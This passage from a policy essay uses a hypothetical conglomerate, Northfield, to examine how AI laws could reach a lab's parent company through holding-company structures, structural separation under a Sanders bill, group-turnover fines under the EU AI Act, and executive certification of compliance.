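The parent also makes decisions that affect safety, such as the size of the security budget, and a law that binds only Northfield Research does not cover those decisions. It would be enough for the law to also require the parent to fund the safety plan and to put in writing any instruction that overrides it, without making the parent write the plan itself.

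Applying every duty to the whole group would be absurd, because nobody needs to vet the drivers of Northfield's vans as potential saboteurs. A few duties are still worth extending to every affiliate:

- Tell Northfield Research promptly about incidents involving the model.
- Do not copy or move the weights without its permission.
- Protect any account that gives access to the model.

The shops would hardly notice these rules. The insurer would have to train some of its staff.

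### The intermediate holding company

Under Dodd-Frank, a company can pass the 85% test and still earn up to 15% of its revenue outside finance. Section 167 therefore lets the Federal Reserve require a designated company to move its financial activities into an intermediate holding company, a subsidiary that sits between the parent and the regulated businesses. The company has 90 days to do so, unless the Federal Reserve allows longer.

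The Federal Reserve must require this step when necessary to supervise the financial activities properly or to keep supervision from spreading to the commercial ones. If FSOC invokes section 113(c), the anti-evasion provision, the company may also move its financial activities into an intermediate holding company, or the Federal Reserve may require it to do so.

| Part of the group | Treatment under Section 167 |
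|---|---|
| Intermediate holding company and its subsidiaries | Full supervision, including capital and risk standards |
| Commercial businesses | No supervision |
| The group's own treasury, investments and employee benefits | May stay outside the holding company |
| Parent company | Must support the holding company financially and may have to report under oath on its ability to do so |

The Federal Reserve can also limit transactions between the intermediate holding company and its affiliates, so that the parent cannot drain money from it.

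None of the four companies that FSOC designated seems to have needed an intermediate holding company, but the Federal Reserve has used the same structure for foreign banks. Since 2016, it has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of assets in US subsidiaries to hold those subsidiaries through a single American company, which must meet its own capital requirements. Barclays and Deutsche Bank both set one up.

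A new company, Northfield AI Holdings, could own Northfield Research and the weights. The parent would have to support the new company, which would solve the problem of the unpaid fine. A supervisor with power over transactions with affiliates could stop the weights from leaving the holding company without consent.

Whether to include Northfield Cloud is a harder choice. If it joined the holding company, supervision would cover the machines that store the weights, but also a $400 million business that rents data centres to outsiders. Northfield's main business is AI computing, so this wider coverage seems acceptable.

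The insurance and logistics units would stay outside the regulated entity, and here the approach used in banking law works poorly. Dodd-Frank can safely leave out a company's own treasury because managing a retailer's cash does not endanger anyone else, but a company's own use of a frontier model might. An AI law that copied the exclusion for in-house activities would leave out the uses that matter most at Northfield. The supervisor could fix this by setting conditions for any contract under which Northfield AI Holdings supplies the model to an affiliate.

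### A laboratory in its parent's data centres

An intermediate holding company works less well when the laboratory and the rest of the group share machines. Google DeepMind trains Gemini on chips that Google designs, in data centres that also run Search and YouTube and serve cloud customers. Alphabet could move the researchers and the legal title to the weights into such a company, but copies of the weights would still be stored on thousands of servers, because the servers need them to answer users' questions.

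If the holding company owned the data centres, an AI supervisor would oversee the infrastructure behind most of Alphabet's business. Without the data centres, the holding company would own the model weights but could not secure them, and the supervisor would have oversight only of that company.

Banking law offers a better model for shared services. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, regulators can examine a contractor's work for a bank as if the bank had done it itself. The contractor does not become a bank, and the regulator gains no authority over its work for other customers. An AI supervisor could examine how Google's data centres protect and run Gemini, without any authority over the advertising business that uses the same buildings. The rule would work equally well for Anthropic, which rents computing from other companies.

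A supervisor would also need to know that the service would continue. A laboratory inside Alphabet cannot monitor its model or investigate an incident if the parent switches off its servers to save money. The supervisor could require a written contract between the holding company and the data-centre business that neither could end without a year's notice.

### Structural separation in the Sanders bill

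Structural separation goes further than an intermediate holding company because it ends the parent's ownership. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would force large groups to give up either their AI businesses or all their other businesses.

The bill covers a corporation or partnership whose AI businesses bring in more than $200 million in gross receipts in a year. Four kinds of business count: AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, and developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations. An aggregation rule borrowed from tax law combines the receipts of companies under common control, which generally means more than 50% ownership.

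The Federal Trade Commission would have to make each company that meets the test complete its separation within 90 days. After that, the AI company:

- could not run any other kind of business
- could not own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance any other kind of business
- could not belong to an entity with any other kind of business
- could not share a director or officer with an entity that is not a covered AI company
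- could not take part in a joint venture with such an entity

The separated company would then owe a tax in new shares, which it would issue to the Treasury until the government held 50% of every class. If it had 100 million shares, it would have to issue another 100 million. Whenever it issued more shares later, for example to pay its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

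Northfield Research's $60 million in receipts would fall short of the test on its own, but the aggregation rule adds Northfield Cloud's $400 million in data-centre rent, and the total of $460 million brings both companies under the bill. The insurer would not become an AI company, since it only uses the model. Northfield Research and Northfield Cloud could stay together, but because the parent owns shops, it would have to part with both, probably by giving their shares to its own shareholders.

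The main reason for the separation is to keep the tax off the shops. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders explained in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the separation would ensure the public got a stake in the AI business. Without it, the government would also own half of Northfield's warehouses. The bill also has a drafting problem. The separated company owes the tax at the 90-day deadline even if the separation is incomplete, so if Northfield were late, the company that owed the tax might not exist yet.

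The ban on ownership is unclear too, because the bill does not define what it means for another entity to "hold" an AI company. If the word means control, Microsoft could keep its 27% stake in OpenAI. If it means owning any shares, Microsoft would have to sell, and perhaps every pension fund with a few shares in an AI company would too. An individual is probably not an "entity", so Elon Musk could keep his shares in both SpaceX and a separated xAI. But he could not be a director or officer of both companies.

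### The case for and against separation

Separation would make the AI company simpler to regulate. Its revenue would all come from AI, its directors would not also run a retail business, and its accounts would show what it spent. Northfield's insurer would become an ordinary customer, so supplying it with the model would clearly count as deployment in California. The insurer could also sue over a faulty model, and no retailer could rush the release of an update.

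The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the forced split "massively destabilizing" in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. The bill's deadline looks unrealistic, since GE needed more than a year to sell most of GE Capital.

A better objection to separation is financial. Northfield Research spent $700 million on AI last year, while the two AI companies together earned $460 million from outsiders. Profits from the group's shops cover the difference. A separated company would have to raise the money from investors or sell more AI quickly, although the insurer and the logistics unit would then have to pay for the model too. A laboratory with a rich parent can afford to hold back a model that is not ready. Separation could therefore replace pressure from the parent with pressure from the market, and it isn't obvious that the market pressure would be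 weaker.

The bill would also split up groups that have never trained a frontier model. A property company with $200 million in rent from AI data centres would have to give up its office blocks. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill would probably reach well beyond the industry's leading firms. Most of its other criticisms concern the tax. For example, it fears that rivals would coordinate because one government commission would vote the shares of every large AI company, even though the bill forbids the commission from causing this. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring separation without the tax.

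Separating a laboratory from its parent seems drastic if the only aim is safety. A supervisor can control copies of the weights and inspect data centres under the lighter arrangements borrowed from banking. Only separation fully removes the parent's influence, but there is little evidence so far that parents have made their laboratories less careful.

### Whose revenue sets the fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its "annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu. A provider with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million.

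If Northfield Research is the provider and only its own $60 million in sales counts, 3% of its turnover is $1.8 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. Charging sister companies for the model would raise Northfield's turnover, but the group sets those prices. If the whole group's turnover counts, the maximum is $2.4 billion.

Article 101 refers only to "providers" and does not settle which figure to use. Article 99, which covers other breaches of the Act, bases its maximum on the turnover of an "undertaking", according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. In EU competition law, an undertaking can include a parent and all its subsidiaries. In 2025 the Court of Justice applied that meaning to data protection fines in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, so the maximum fine depended on the turnover of the undertaking to which ILVA belonged, not only on ILVA's own. The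 Commission could argue that the same meaning applies under Article 101, and Northfield could reply that legislators used a different word on purpose.

If only the provider's own turnover counts, a group could keep the maximum at €15 million by making a small company the provider.

| Rule | Maximum if only Northfield Research's outside sales count | Maximum if the whole group counts |
|---|---|---|
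| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million | $2.4 billion |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's proposal | Grows with global revenue; no rate given | Grows with global revenue; no rate given |

Only large developers face SB 53's penalty, and the penalty does not increase with the group's revenue. Anthropic would also have penalties rise with repeated violations, but does not specify whether the revenue used to set them includes affiliates' revenue.

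A maximum fine based on group revenue can also be more than the subsidiary could pay. A regulator that fined Northfield Research $2.4 billion would bankrupt it and collect almost nothing. EU competition law avoids this by making the parent jointly liable when it had decisive influence over the subsidiary, and it presumes such influence when the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares. The AI Act's text on fines for model providers contains no such rule. A law that bases fines on group revenue should make the parent liable for them.

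### Who signs for compliance

SB 53 requires a developer to have internal governance practices and forbids it to make materially misleading statements about its compliance, but no named person has to vouch for its safety framework. At least once a quarter, the developer must share employees' anonymous warnings with its officers and directors. At Northfield, those are the officers and directors of Northfield Research, so the parent's board might never see the warnings.

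Anthropic would go further and require each company to identify in its framework the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. The company would also certify its compliance to a government agency every year, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But Northfield Research could name its head of safety, who cannot stop the parent's finance director from cutting the budget.

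Financial law has dealt with this problem in two ways. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed US company must personally certify its financial reports. They must also maintain systems that bring them important information from its subsidiaries, so they cannot plead ignorance of what happens there. Since 2016, British bank regulators have instead approved named senior managers with written responsibilities. A person at the parent company who has significant influence over the bank may need approval too, though this does not make the parent a bank.

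The British approach suits a conglomerate better. Northfield's chief executive could sign a certificate about the AI laboratory without understanding much of it, and would probably rely on a chain of smaller certificates from subordinates. It would be more useful for executives to certify the decisions they made themselves. The head of Northfield Research would certify the tests and safeguards, and the executive who controls its budget would certify that the group provided the money the plan required and did not overrule it.
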